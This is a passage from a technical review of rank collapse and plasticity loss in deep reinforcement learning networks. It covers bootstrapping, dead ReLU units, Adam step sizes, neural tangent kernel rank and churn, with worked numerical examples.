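Kumar and colleagues also analysed a second model which, unlike the first, has features. It is a deep linear network, a stack of weight matrices with no activation functions between them. The product of the matrices below the final layer, *F*, turns a description of a state and action into features. If the inputs vary in enough directions, the exact rank of the features equals that of *F*.

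Suppose that *F* is a product of *L* matrices that start with the same singular values, and that gradient steps are vanishingly small. Each singular value σ of *F* then changes at a rate proportional to σ raised to the power 2 − 2/*L*, multiplied by the strength of the loss gradient along that singular direction. With three matrices the power is 4/3. If the gradient is equally strong for singular values of 1 and 0.1, the larger is ten times as big but grows about 22 times as fast, so the gap widens and srank tends to fall. With two matrices the power is 1, so both grow by the same percentage unless the gradient is stronger for one of them. The features must also be growing, because the same factor makes large singular values shrink faster when the gradient reduces them. On Atari, the large singular values did grow disproportionately.

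Supervised networks also have this bias toward low rank, but they train on the same labels repeatedly, so any detail they have lost still produces error. A bootstrapping network computes its next targets using its own predictions, which lack the lost detail.

Following that process through many rounds took a bold simplification. The exact form of gradient descent's preference for low rank is unknown, so Kumar and colleagues assumed that each round ends at the minimum of

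*‖Q − y‖² + κ · srank(F)*,

where κ is greater than zero and sets the strength of the preference. Suppose that κ is 0.1, srank is 5, there are no rewards, and the targets are just the network's previous predictions. Copying the old weights gives no error and a penalty of 0.5. Dropping the weakest direction might add 0.06 of error but saves 0.1 in penalty, for a total of 0.46. In the next round the targets come from a network with four directions. Nothing in them calls for the fifth, and the fourth may go in the same way.

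Rewards and transitions can put directions back. Let *cⱼ* be the most that they can raise srank in round *j*, and let *eⱼ* be the error left at the end of that round. Then

*srank(Fₖ) ≤ srank(F₀) + (c₁ + … + cₖ) − (e₁/κ₁ + … + eₖ/κₖ)*.

If the *c* terms are large, this bound allows srank to rise, and the assumptions don't determine how large they are in general. The *c* terms are zero when the targets are very close to the previous predictions, as they are when a value network has nearly converged. Srank then cannot rise in the next round, and it falls if some error remains. This guarantee covers only one round at a time, because an update may move the network out of the region where the guarantee holds. It also weakens as the remaining error shrinks. In a rough check on the Atari game Seaquest, the transitions' contribution to *c* was mostly negative in one pair of runs and small or positive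 in another.

The argument also assumes a fixed policy and dataset, and a network that can represent every target exactly. The srank penalty is the most important assumption, because it builds a preference for low rank into every round, so the argument only has to prove that the effect compounds. The argument also leaves out dead units, a serious omission, because a network without activation functions cannot have them.

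### Features that shrink when rewards are rare

In a game where the agent almost never scores, the targets are close to zero for long stretches of training. Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, derived equations for how features change under temporal-difference learning, and Lyle and colleagues applied them to this case in 2022. With no reward and very small steps, the feature matrix Φ follows

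*dΦ/dt = −α(I − γP)Φwwᵀ*,

where α is the learning rate and *w* holds the output weights. The factor *wwᵀ* restricts the change to the one direction in feature space that the output uses. A single output with fixed weights therefore drives one direction towards zero and leaves the others alone. If the output weights shrink to zero first, the features stop changing altogether.

The picture changes if the network has a great many outputs, each with its own random, fixed weights. Together they cover all directions equally, and with suitable scaling the equation becomes

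*dΦ/dt = −(I − γP)Φ*.

A pattern across states that *P* multiplies by μ now decays at the rate 1 − γμ. With γ at 0.99, a pattern that is the same in every state (μ = 1) decays at a rate of 0.01, and one with μ = 0.5 decays at a rate of 0.505. After 10 units of time, the uniform pattern keeps 90 percent of its size and the second pattern keeps less than 1 percent. All the features eventually vanish, but the uniform pattern vanishes most slowly, so it dominates what remains and srank falls to 1.

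Lyle and Rowland drew a more optimistic conclusion from the same equation. The patterns that decay slowly describe which states lead to one another, so an agent learns the structure of its environment even without rewards. Both conclusions are correct, because the features align with informative patterns while becoming too small and too concentrated to use easily.

If the outputs fitted Monte Carlo returns instead, the same derivation would give *dΦ/dt = −Φ*. Every pattern would decay at the same rate, so the features would still vanish but srank would not change. In the model without rewards, therefore, the zero targets cause the shrinking and bootstrapping causes the concentration. In the version where rewards affect the features, every feature ends up as a scaled copy of the value function, so srank is 1 with either kind of target. This overpredicts rank collapse, because real networks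 that fitted Monte Carlo returns gained rank.

Experiments on Atari partly support the model. Lyle and colleagues compared several agents on a few games and found a consistent downward trend in the fixed-cut-off count only where rewards were sparse. The drop was most pronounced in QR-DQN, an agent that predicts many quantiles of the return for each action instead of a single average. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, nearly all those outputs have to fit zero, so QR-DQN comes closest to the model with many outputs. An agent that also had to predict random extra signals kept a higher count. But sparse rewards can't fully explain the decline, since Rainbow's count fell after the first 10 million frames in most of the 57 games.

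Real agents also train their output weights. When Lyle and Rowland did this in a small gridworld, the features followed different paths from the predicted ones. In a ReLU network, small features also make it easier for an update to push a unit below zero on every input, after which the unit outputs zero and receives no gradient.

### Whether bootstrapping is enough

Bootstrapping alone is not enough to collapse a value network's rank. Gulcehre and colleagues used Q-learning to train agents on logged play from DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional first-person tasks. The rank of a recurrent network with tanh units did not collapse, but it fell to very small values when they replaced tanh with ReLU in the recurrent cell, or replaced the whole recurrent part with a plain ReLU network. All these networks bootstrapped, so the difference in rank came from the activation function.

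Collapse can also happen without bootstrapping. *Behaviour cloning* is supervised learning in which a network learns to imitate the actions in a log. On Atari, the rank of these networks did not collapse at the default settings, but it did at high learning rates, where the number of dead ReLU units also rose. A dead unit adds a column of zeros to the feature matrix, so a 512-unit layer with 450 dead units has a rank of at most 62. Across the Atari runs, the number of dead units at the end of training correlated strongly with the final rank. The sharp drop in rank during the first few updates must have another cause, because few units were dead at that point.

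Gulcehre and colleagues also tested whether reusing data explains the collapse. They trained two networks side by side on the same batches in the same order, but only one of them chose the actions that produced the data. The passive network ended with the lower rank. Data reuse can't explain this difference, because both networks reused the data equally. It may well speed up a collapse, though, as it did when Kumar and colleagues added gradient steps.

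Bootstrapping still mattered in these experiments. Networks trained by temporal-difference learning collapsed at lower learning rates than behaviour-cloning networks did. In another test, the researchers trained an online agent for 50 million frames, froze a copy to keep generating data, and trained a second copy on that data. The second copy's rank stayed flat with Q-learning but rose with Monte Carlo returns, which agrees with the earlier control. The agent's scores still fell with Monte Carlo returns.

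Both studies therefore indicate that in the standard case, where a ReLU value network trains for a long time on a limited pool of data, bootstrapping makes low rank more likely and Monte Carlo targets lead to a higher rank. Kumar and colleagues went too far when they concluded that the problem arises only with bootstrapped updates, and their own robot tasks show that those updates don't always lower the rank. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still presents a progressive loss of effective rank as a general property of networks trained on bootstrapped targets.

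Bootstrapping can even build useful features. In *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied ReLU value networks with one hidden layer on artificial problems whose values depend on hidden quadratic functions of the state. They proved that the first informative update aligns the hidden features with the quadratic signal in the targets, and that updating the whole network predicts better than updating only its output layer. Even an inaccurate value estimate for a later stage could teach the network something useful about an earlier stage with no reward. These theorems cover alignment and prediction error, not rank, over a fairly short period of training, so they don't contradict a collapse in rank much later.

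Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. Neither of the theoretical arguments from 2020 involves ReLU units, so if they explained the whole collapse, it should occur in tanh networks too. On small control problems, Gulcehre and colleagues found that tanh networks lost some rank, but less than ReLU networks. One explanation that fits both studies is that bootstrapping narrows the features moderately in many networks, and that dead units turn this into a collapse in ReLU networks. Unstable bootstrapped targets would then lower rank both by narrowing the features and, presumably, by making units die at lower learning rates.

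The re-initialisation experiment is hard to reconcile with that explanation, because replacing all the weights removes any dead units, so units would have to die again in every round. Kumar and colleagues ran that control only in the maze, with two hidden layers of 64 units, and reported no counts of dead units. Repeating it with those counts would show whether the targets alone can pass a collapse from one round to the next.

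## How changing tasks leave dead units, large weights and fewer feature directions

A network can lose feature directions when its task keeps changing, even without bootstrapping. Researchers have studied this mostly in image classifiers, where they can change the labels when they choose and observe how the units respond.

### One task switch, step by step

In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained a small ReLU network to memorise random labels for the MNIST images of handwritten digits. After the network converged, they reshuffled the labels and continued training from the same weights and optimiser state.

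Such a network computes a score, or *logit*, for each of the ten classes and turns the logits into probabilities. Its loss on an image is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct label. Suppose *p* is 0.999 before the switch, so the loss is 0.001. If the network gives the new label a probability of 0.0001, the loss jumps to 9.2. Giving every class a probability of 0.1 would reduce the loss to 2.3. The network can therefore remove three quarters of its loss by becoming less confident, without learning anything about the new labels.

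Training did begin that way. Lyle and colleagues call this phase *erasing*, and they traced how it kills units:

1. Over roughly the first hundred steps, the logits shrank and the predictions became more uniform.
2. Logits can shrink because the final layer's weights shrink or because the features do. In this network, the features shrank.
3. ReLU features are never negative, so shrinking them means lowering the inputs to active units. For many units, the gradient pushed the input down on every training image at once.
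4. The optimiser's steps were too large at this point. Within a handful of steps, some units had negative inputs on every image and were dead.

The updates raised the inputs to other units on every image. A ReLU unit whose input is always positive outputs that input unchanged, so it acts as a linear function. Lyle and colleagues call such units *linearised*, or "zombie", units.

In the next phase, *disentanglement*, the network starts to fit the new labels. The gradients now differ more from image to image, and some of the dead units recover, but not all. A dead unit's own weights receive no gradient, but changes in earlier layers can raise its input above zero again.

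Sudden switches do the most harm. In another test, the researchers relabelled between 1 and 100 percent of CIFAR-10 images at a time, keeping the total amount of relabelling equal. Changing 1 percent at a time barely affected later learning, and changing larger fractions made it decline more steeply.

### Adam's outdated averages

The oversized steps come from Adam, the default optimiser in deep reinforcement learning. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average *m* of the gradient *g* and another, *v*, of its square:

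*m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g*

*v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²*

*step = α · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)*

Here α is the learning rate and ε is a small constant. The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero. This correction hardly matters late in training. With the usual settings, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, *m* mostly reflects the last ten or so gradients and *v* the last thousand. When a switch makes the gradients jump, *m* catches up long before *v* does, so Adam divides a large number by a small one.

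Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, calculated the effect for a gradient that has been constant for a long time and then becomes *k* times as large. With ε = 0, the size of the *n*th step after the jump, in multiples of α, is

*(β₁ⁿ + k(1 − β₁ⁿ)) / √(β₂ⁿ + k²(1 − β₂ⁿ))*.

| Steps after the jump | Usual settings, k = 10 | Usual settings, k extremely large | β₁ = β₂ = 0.9, k = 10 |
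|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.81 | 3.16 | 0.58 |
| 12 | 5.05 | 6.57 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 3.10 | 3.24 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | 1.26 | 1.00 |

Before the jump, every step has size 1. Ellis and colleagues highlight the first step after a very large jump, which has size √10, or about 3.2, but by their formula the largest step comes around the twelfth, at about 6.6. The last column never exceeds 1 because, when β₁ and β₂ are equal, *m* and *v* are averages with the same weights, and an average can't exceed the square root of the average of the squares.

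The experimental results are mostly consistent with this account. In the 2024 experiment, resetting Adam's state at the switch roughly halved the number of dead units. In 2023, Lyle and colleagues repeatedly relabelled MNIST and found that default Adam diverged and saturated most of the network's ReLU units. A larger ε and a faster-moving *v* prevented this. *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (2026) notes that reinforcement-learning studies have reduced some failures by bringing β₁ and β₂ closer together, though this isn't always the best choice. Ellis and colleagues found no significant benefit from setting the two equal for PPO agents in Craftax-Classic, a survival game.

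One remedy resets only the step counter in Adam's bias correction whenever the targets change, which for DQN means at every target-network update. On a set of ten Atari games, this raised DQN's score from 28.8 to 65.7 percent of human level. Resetting Adam's running averages as well gave only 23.5 percent, so the old averages evidently contained useful information. These comparisons cover scores and step sizes, so they don't show whether the gain came from keeping units alive. Adam affects feature rank only indirectly, if at all, through what its large steps do to the units.

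### How silent, linear and duplicate units affect rank

Each dead unit leaves a column of zeros in the feature matrix, so the matrix's rank can't exceed the number of live units. The measured effective rank can still rise when a unit dies. For example, three perpendicular feature columns with lengths 10, 1 and 1 have a stable rank of 1.02. If the unit behind the longest column dies, the stable rank rises to 2, because the two remaining columns are equally long. The number of singular values above a fixed cut-off can't rise in this way, since setting a column to zero never increases a singular value.

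*Dormant* units are a looser category. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, score unit *i* in a layer of *H* units by its average absolute output relative to the layer's:

*sᵢ = E|hᵢ| / ((1/H) Σₖ E|hₖ|)*,

where E averages over inputs. A unit is τ-dormant if *sᵢ* ≤ τ. With τ = 0 and ReLU units, dormant means dead on the inputs tested. Sokar and colleagues used τ = 0 to study the phenomenon and usually 0.1 when resetting dormant units. (They write that the scores in a layer sum to 1, but with this formula they average 1.)

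With a positive threshold, the arithmetic link between dormant units and rank no longer holds. For example, three units in a layer might output 1 on each of 1,000 states, while a fourth outputs 10 on one state and 0 on the rest. The fourth unit's score is 0.013, so it counts as dormant at τ = 0.1. But it is the only unit that distinguishes any state from the others, and removing it would lower the exact rank from 2 to 1.

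Sokar and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and found that the number of dormant units fell when the labels stayed fixed but jumped each time the labels were shuffled. Dormant units also accumulated in offline Atari agents, whose data never change, but declined when those agents trained on fixed random targets. Changing targets therefore seem to matter more than changing inputs. Most dormant units stayed dormant, and removing them during training didn't affect the agents' scores.

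The researchers trained a DQN agent until it had many dormant units, then tested whether it could still learn by training it to copy the outputs of a better agent. Its performance worsened as training went on, while a fresh network steadily improved. The trained network had clearly lost plasticity, but it differed from the fresh one in all its weights, so the comparison can't show that dormant units were the cause.

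Linearised units still pass gradients and can still have varied outputs, so a few of them don't necessarily lower the rank. But they can no longer create new directions. For example, one feature with values 1, 2 and 3 in three states can feed three ReLU units that output (1, 2, 3), (0, 1, 2) and (0, 0, 1), three independent directions. If all three units were linear, their outputs could only combine (1, 2, 3) with a constant, giving at most two independent directions.

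Lyle and colleagues analysed the extreme case, a network with one output and no biases in which every unit is linear. The rank of its neural tangent kernel can't exceed the rank of the input data. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so a small training step could change the network's outputs for 10,000 images in at most 784 independent ways. Leaky ReLU units keep a small slope below zero, so they can't die, but they can still become effectively linear, and networks that use them also lost plasticity.

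But linearity doesn't in itself make a model hard to retrain. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) proves that earlier tasks affect a linear model's training on a new task only through the distance between its weights at the start of that task and the new solution. A network full of linearised units is limited mainly in which functions it can fit.

Duplicate units also lower the rank, because the second copy adds a column to the feature matrix but no new direction. Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, proved that gradient descent can't undo either exact duplication or permanent saturation. Two units with the same incoming and outgoing weights produce the same output and receive the same gradient, so every update changes them in the same way. When the researchers widened trained networks with exact copies of their units,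 neither plain gradient descent nor Adam could separate the copies. In simple networks, adding noise at 1 percent of the gradient's size for a single step was enough to start separating them. Since exact copies are unlikely to arise from random starting weights, the theorem is probably more useful for explaining why dead units persist than why similar units do.

### Growing weights and large-mean targets

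Weights also tend to grow as tasks accumulate. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) suggests one reason this could slow learning. Adam limits each step to roughly the learning rate, so 100 steps of 0.001 in the same direction move a weight by 0.1. That is enough to reverse the sign of a weight of 0.05, but it changes a weight of 5 by only 2 percent.

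The link between weight size and feature rank is only a correlation. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every weight in a layer doubles the layer's outputs. This leaves every measure of effective rank unchanged except the count of singular values above a fixed cut-off. Weight growth could change the rank if it strengthens some directions more than others, or if units die as the weights grow.

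Lyle and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 15 million steps, relabelling the images repeatedly, and the weights grew in every architecture they tried. In networks with normalisation layers, which rescale the inputs to units, performance on new tasks fell smoothly as the weights grew. In networks without them, growth levelled off once many units had saturated, because saturated units pass no gradient. A network with smaller weights can therefore be less plastic than one with larger weights. Weight growth may matter less in Atari agents, since in the game Seaquest their weights stayed several orders of magnitude below the level that caused problems in the classifiers.

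Targets with a large mean can lower the measured rank even when the task never changes. This matters for value networks because their targets often rise as the agent improves. For example, with a reward of 1 at every step and a discount factor of 0.99, the true value is 100.

To separate this effect from bootstrapping, Lyle and colleagues trained networks on random targets plus a constant of 0, 8, 16 or 32, then on new random targets. Networks first trained with a larger constant fitted the new targets worse, whether the new targets kept that constant or averaged zero. Targets that varied more widely around zero did not cause this problem.

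The final layer has a bias that could supply the constant, but the networks hardly used it and instead learned a nearly constant feature direction. Without layer normalisation, the largest singular value of the features rose from around 10³ for targets averaging zero to around 10⁸ for targets averaging 100. Suppose a layer has 101 singular values of 10³, and one of them grows to 10⁸. Srank falls from 100 to 1, although the other 100 directions are as strong as before. Subtracting the mean feature vector before measuring would remove most of this effect. The largest singular value stayed high after training switched to targets averaging zero, so an agent's measured rank could stay low when it moves from a game with high values to the next one.

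### Hundreds of tasks in a row

Dohare and colleagues tracked these changes over much longer sequences of tasks. In their Online Permuted MNIST, each task scrambles the pixels of all 60,000 images in a new way, and the network sees every image once before the next task begins. The network has three hidden layers, each with 2,000 ReLU units in the main experiments. Accuracy rose over the first tasks and then fell steadily through task 800. Over the same period, dead units became more common, the average weight magnitude grew and the entropy rank of the features fell.

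With plain gradient descent, up to 25 percent of the units died at the largest learning rate shown. This method has no running averages to become outdated, so Adam can't be the only cause. But Adam does make the problem worse. About 60 percent of units died early on with Adam, the rank dropped sharply and the loss of plasticity was catastrophic.

Networks without ReLU units can also lose plasticity. On a small regression problem whose inputs changed slowly, networks with each of six activation functions, including tanh and leaky ReLU, ended up with higher errors than they had reached early in training.

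The decline can cancel the benefit of having hidden layers. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, used a sequence of 2,000 tasks, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of ImageNet photograph apart. Accuracy on unseen images fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the last, about the level of a linear model. Either linearised or dead units would produce that result.

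### Low-rank solutions as starting points

Dohare and colleagues suggest how falling rank could explain the decline. Gradient descent finds a low-rank solution to each task, and the network starts the next task from that solution. The rank therefore keeps falling, and the network can represent fewer solutions at the start of each new task.

For feature rank to keep falling across tasks, some effect must accumulate. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) notes, when discussing Hessian rank, that networks tend to reach a lower-rank solution wherever they start. If the same were true of features, and every task brought their rank to about the same level, the rank would drop after the first task and then stay there. Dead units could explain a continuing fall, because few recover and each new task can kill more.

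The comparison between training methods is harder to reconcile with the idea that lower rank goes with greater loss of plasticity. On Online Permuted MNIST, ordinary training lost the most plasticity of three methods, although its features had the highest entropy rank. *Shrink and Perturb*, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step and adds random noise, had a lower rank but almost eliminated the loss. L2 regularisation, which only penalises large weights, had the lowest rank and also lost less plasticity than ordinary training.

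In these experiments, effective rank is a poor guide to which networks can still learn, even when judged by its trend rather than its level. The rank stopped falling after about 200 tasks under Shrink and Perturb, but it also stopped falling under dropout, which randomly silences units during training and made the loss of plasticity worse. Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that none of their three measures explains the dropout result. Low-rank starting points may still contribute to the loss of plasticity.

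### A theory of lost rank and lost gradient

In *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) offer a theory that, in value-based agents, changing data and targets lower the rank of the neural tangent kernel and weaken the gradient at the start of each round of training. They prove a result about the gradient but argue for the loss of rank without proving it.

The proof concerns fitted Q-iteration, in which the agent fits its value estimates to bootstrapped targets after every episode. It makes three main assumptions:

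- Each round of fitting reaches the exact minimum of its loss.
- The replay buffer keeps every episode and gives them all equal weight.
- There is enough data for the average loss over the buffer to match the expected loss.

When round *k* begins, the newest episode makes up 1/*k* of the buffer. The network is still at the minimum from the previous round, where the gradient on the old data with the old targets is zero. The gradient that remains is

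*(1/k) · (gradient on the newest episode, with the old targets) + E[2(old target − new target)∇f]*,

where *f* is the network's value estimate and E averages over the buffer. The first term fades as experience accumulates. After 1,000 episodes of one game, for example, ten episodes of a second game make up only 1 percent of the buffer.

The second term, which Wu and colleagues call target drift, has no factor of 1/*k*. It disappears at the last step of an episode, where the target is just the reward. At earlier steps, bootstrapped targets can change a lot between rounds, and the theorem doesn't limit that change. Wu and colleagues therefore overreach when they call gradient decay "inherent and unavoidable" in reinforcement learning.

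The assumptions also leave out two features of ordinary agents. DQN's replay buffer has a fixed size and discards its oldest data, so the share of new experience doesn't shrink forever. Adam divides by the recent size of the gradient, so a uniformly weaker gradient would leave its steps about the same size, although noise from old data might still obscure the new signal. If the weak signal comes from the mixture of data rather than the weights, it would slow the agent without being a loss of plasticity in the sense used here, and a probe task with new targets for every input wouldn't detect it.

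If a network is wide enough, random initial weights give its neural tangent kernel full rank with probability 1. Existing proofs that gradient descent can fit any targets rely on a well-behaved kernel. After the first round of training, the weights are no longer random, so full rank is no longer guaranteed. This doesn't show that the rank falls, which would require some process that pushes the weights towards low rank, such as unit death.

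Lyle and colleagues compared the kernel of a fresh network with those of three networks that had lost plasticity. One had lost it through training on targets with a large mean, and the other two, one with ReLU units and one with leaky ReLU units, through repeated relabelling. In all three, the gradients for different inputs overlapped more than in the fresh network, and the part of the kernel that describes these overlaps was close to low rank.

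High rank doesn't guarantee learning either. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) constructs networks whose features and kernel have high rank but whose gradient on a particular new task is exactly zero. For squared error, this can happen only if the kernel is not full rank and the remaining error lies entirely in the directions it lacks. The constructions are deliberately artificial and don't model normal training.

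Wu and colleagues' experiments mainly support the part of the theory about gradients. When a simulated humanoid learning to run sampled its older experience more often, its gradients shrank and its performance worsened. Their proposed remedy, sample weight decay, had the opposite effect. They measured plasticity with GraMa, which identifies units that receive unusually small gradients, so they did not test whether kernel rank fell in their agents as the theory predicts.

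## Why low-rank features could slow later learning

An agent with low-rank features will learn a later task more slowly than a fresh network would if three conditions hold. First, training on earlier tasks has left some states with nearly the same features, so the final layer can't separate them. Second, the later task requires different outputs in those states. Third, gradient descent can't quickly rebuild the feature directions that distinguish them. Often these conditions don't all hold, because the new task may not need the missing directions and the layers below the features can change too.

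### Two states with the same features

Suppose that states A and B both have the feature vector (1, 1), and that a new task requires an output of 0 in A and 1 in B. The final layer must give both states the same output. The best such output is 0.5, which leaves a mean squared error of 0.25, and training that layer further cannot lower it.

Features are rarely identical, so now let B have the features (1, 0.9). An exact fit exists. The weights 10 and −10 give 10 − 10 = 0 in A and 10 − 9 = 1 in B. The trouble is getting there. When plain gradient descent minimises half the sum of squared errors, each step multiplies the vector of errors by

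*I − αΦΦᵀ*,

where α is the learning rate and Φ the feature matrix. Here *ΦΦᵀ* has the rows (2, 1.9) and (1.9, 1.81), and its eigenvalues are about 3.81 and 0.0026. Their ratio, the *condition number*, is about 1,450.

The large eigenvalue sets how fast the two outputs move together, and the small one sets how fast the difference between them changes. Starting from zero weights with α = 1/3.81, the first step brings the outputs to about 0.50 and 0.48, almost what identical features would have given. Halving the remaining error then takes about 1,000 steps, or about 500 even with a learning rate near the largest stable value, just under 2/3.81. If B's features were (1, 0.99), halving it with a learning rate near the largest stable value for those features would take about 55,000 steps.

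Adam doesn't avoid this slowdown because it rescales each weight separately, while the slow direction raises one weight and lowers the other. Each weight must change by 10, which takes roughly 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001.

Srank would not reveal the problem. The smaller singular value makes up 2.6 percent of the sum, so srank is 2, the maximum. The PCA-style rank, which uses squared singular values, is 1. It is the better guide to how fast a final layer can learn, because gradient descent's speed along a direction depends on the squared singular value.

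### Tasks that don't need the missing directions

Low rank does little to slow learning if the merged states have similar targets in the new task. With the features (1, 1) and (1, 0.9), about 52 percent of the initial squared error is in the slow direction when the targets are 0 and 1, compared with only 0.06 percent when both targets are 1. In the second case, the same final layer can fit the targets almost exactly in one gradient step.

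An agent can also misjudge values and still act well. Suppose two actions are worth 5 and 3 in one state, and 7 and 4 in another. A network that merges the states would learn values of 6 and 3.5, and the agent would still choose the better action in both. But bootstrapping would pass the wrong values back to earlier states, where they might change the agent's choice.

Wu and colleagues proved a bound on the gap between an agent's expected return and the best possible return. The bound depends only on how far the agent's values are from their bootstrapped targets along the trajectories of its own policy and of an optimal one, so merging two states that neither policy visits does not harm the return. In a summary of earlier research, Ahn and colleagues report that feature rank correlated strongly with plasticity loss only when the reward function was easy or hard to learn, so the relationship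 seems to depend on the task as well as the network.

### Earlier layers can separate merged states

The main objection to this argument is that agents don't train only their final layer. Suppose states A and B have inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a single hidden unit has incoming weights of 1 and 1 and an outgoing weight of 1. The unit outputs 1 in both states, so their features are identical and have rank 1. The task again calls for 0 in A and 1 in B. If all three weights train with a learning rate of 0.2, the outputs reach about 0.2 and 0.9 in ten steps. The network separates the states easily because gradient descent can lower the incoming weight that only A uses.

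Compression is also a normal result of successful learning, so a low rank at the end of a task may only mean that the network has solved it. A classifier with ten classes can map every image in a class to the same point and classify perfectly, using at most ten directions. An agent with 18 actions needs no more than 18 features to represent any set of action values, since each feature can be the value of one action. Gradient descent also tends towards simple functions, and giving similar inputs similar representations helps a network generalise.

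Dohare and colleagues suggest one reason the starting rank might still matter when every layer trains. According to the *lottery ticket hypothesis*, a randomly initialised network contains small subnetworks, or winning tickets, that could learn the task well by themselves. A network that starts a task with low-rank features may contain fewer winning tickets. They left this idea for later work.

Low feature rank should therefore slow learning only when the whole network has also become hard to train. Both the neural tangent kernel, which is computed from the gradients of the network's outputs, and the Hessian of its loss describe the whole network.

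### How far one training step can reach

For a network with one output *f(x)*, let *g(x)* be the gradient of that output with respect to all the weights. The kernel's entry for two inputs is

*N(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′)*.

If the output at *x′* is too low by *e*, a small gradient step on *x′* alone raises the output at *x* by about *αN(x, x′)e*.

If the output gradients for a batch of inputs are the rows of a matrix *J*, then *N = JJᵀ*. A small change δ to the weights changes the outputs by about *Jδ*, and such changes span only as many dimensions as the rank of *N*. This is why the fully linear network had at most 784 independent ways to change its outputs on MNIST. The same limit applies to Adam, since its steps are also small changes to the weights. Within the available dimensions, plain gradient descent is fast where the eigenvalues of *N* are large and slow where they are small, as in the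 two-state example.

The features make up one part of the kernel. The derivative of the output with respect to the final layer's weights is the feature vector itself, so

*N = ΦΦᵀ + N₀*,

where *N₀* comes from all the earlier layers. In the network with one hidden unit, every entry of *ΦΦᵀ* is 1. The earlier weights add 1 to each diagonal entry, which gives the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), with eigenvalues 3 and 1. The kernel has full rank and a condition number of only 3, although the features have rank 1.

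Neither part of the sum has negative eigenvalues, so the parts can't cancel. The kernel's exact rank is therefore at least as high as that of the features, and may be much higher. But its effective rank can be lower than that of the features if the earlier layers add one very large eigenvalue that dominates the others.

Earlier layers can't help if they also give the two states the same activations, or if no gradient reaches them. Dead units block the gradient, and so do outgoing weights of zero. Set the outgoing weight in the small network to zero, and the kernel's rank drops to 1. What happens next depends on the targets:

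- With targets of 0 and 1, the first step makes the outgoing weight nonzero, and the rank returns to 2.
- With targets of −1 and 1, the errors in the two states cancel in the gradient for the outgoing weight. Training on both states together never changes anything.

Training on one state at a time would let this network learn, but the same change would not help every network. In *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues prove that their artificial zero-gradient network for regression stays stuck even with small batches. For 100 inputs, its features have an entropy rank of 98, and all the error lies in the other two dimensions. A newly initialized network that is wide enough would, with high probability, remove nearly all the loss in a single step.

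The proofs that gradient descent can fit any targets require a full-rank kernel. Wu and colleagues explain that the kernel's initial eigenvalues must also be neither extremely large nor extremely small, and that the kernel must stay stable during training.

The measured rank of the kernel also depends on the inputs. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) compares networks trained by gradient descent with networks that evolve by mutation and selection. In gridworlds, the kernel's effective rank rose and fell for every method as the room alternated between two sizes, because a random walk in the larger room comes across fewer distinct views. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the rank depended mostly on the task, because large offsets added to the observations saturated the tanh units. A drop in kernel rank after a task switch may therefore come from the new states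 rather than from damage to the weights.

### When a step changes the wrong outputs

*Churn* is the change a training step causes in a network's outputs for inputs outside the training batch. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* (Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) connects churn to plasticity through the kernel.

In the two-state example, the kernel of the final layer alone has rows (2, 1.9) and (1.9, 1.81). Suppose both outputs start at 0, which is correct for A, but B's should be 1. A step on B with a learning rate of 0.1 raises B's output by 0.181 and A's by 0.19, so it changes the output that was already correct more than the one it was training. With the better-conditioned kernel from the small network, the same step would raise B's output by 0.2 and A's by 0.1.

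Tang and colleagues write the effect on all the errors at once as

*Eₜ₊₁ ≈ (I − αNS)Eₜ*,

where *E* is the vector of differences between the ideal and current outputs. The matrix *S* has a 1 on its diagonal for each input in the batch and zeros elsewhere. If all the off-diagonal entries of *N* were zero, each input would learn independently, as in a lookup table. Such a network would have no churn, but it couldn't generalise either. Churn helps whenever the other outputs needed to move in the same direction.

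They then explain why the kernel's rank might fall from task to task:

1. A fresh network has no plasticity problem. The data that it collects for its first task are limited and call for a fairly simple function.
2. Gradient descent finds such a function by making the gradients for different inputs more alike, which lowers the kernel's rank.
3. Training also alters the outputs, through churn, for inputs that the agent will meet only in later tasks.
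4. When the task changes, the gradients on the new inputs overlap more than they did at initialisation, so each step causes more churn.
5. Unstable learning and falling rank then reinforce each other as the tasks go on.

This argument is informal. As with feature rank, a continuing fall requires some effect that accumulates across tasks. Tang and colleagues propose churn as that effect, but experiments would need to show that churn builds up faster than new learning undoes it.

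Low rank and high churn can also occur separately. A kernel with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has full rank but produces churn. A kernel with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0) has rank 1 and no churn, because no small step can change the second output. Churn accompanies a loss of rank caused by gradients lining up, but not one caused by gradients vanishing. Tang and colleagues' remedy, C-CHAIN, penalises output changes on inputs outside the batch, so it mainly addresses gradients that line up.

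### A flat loss at the start of a new task

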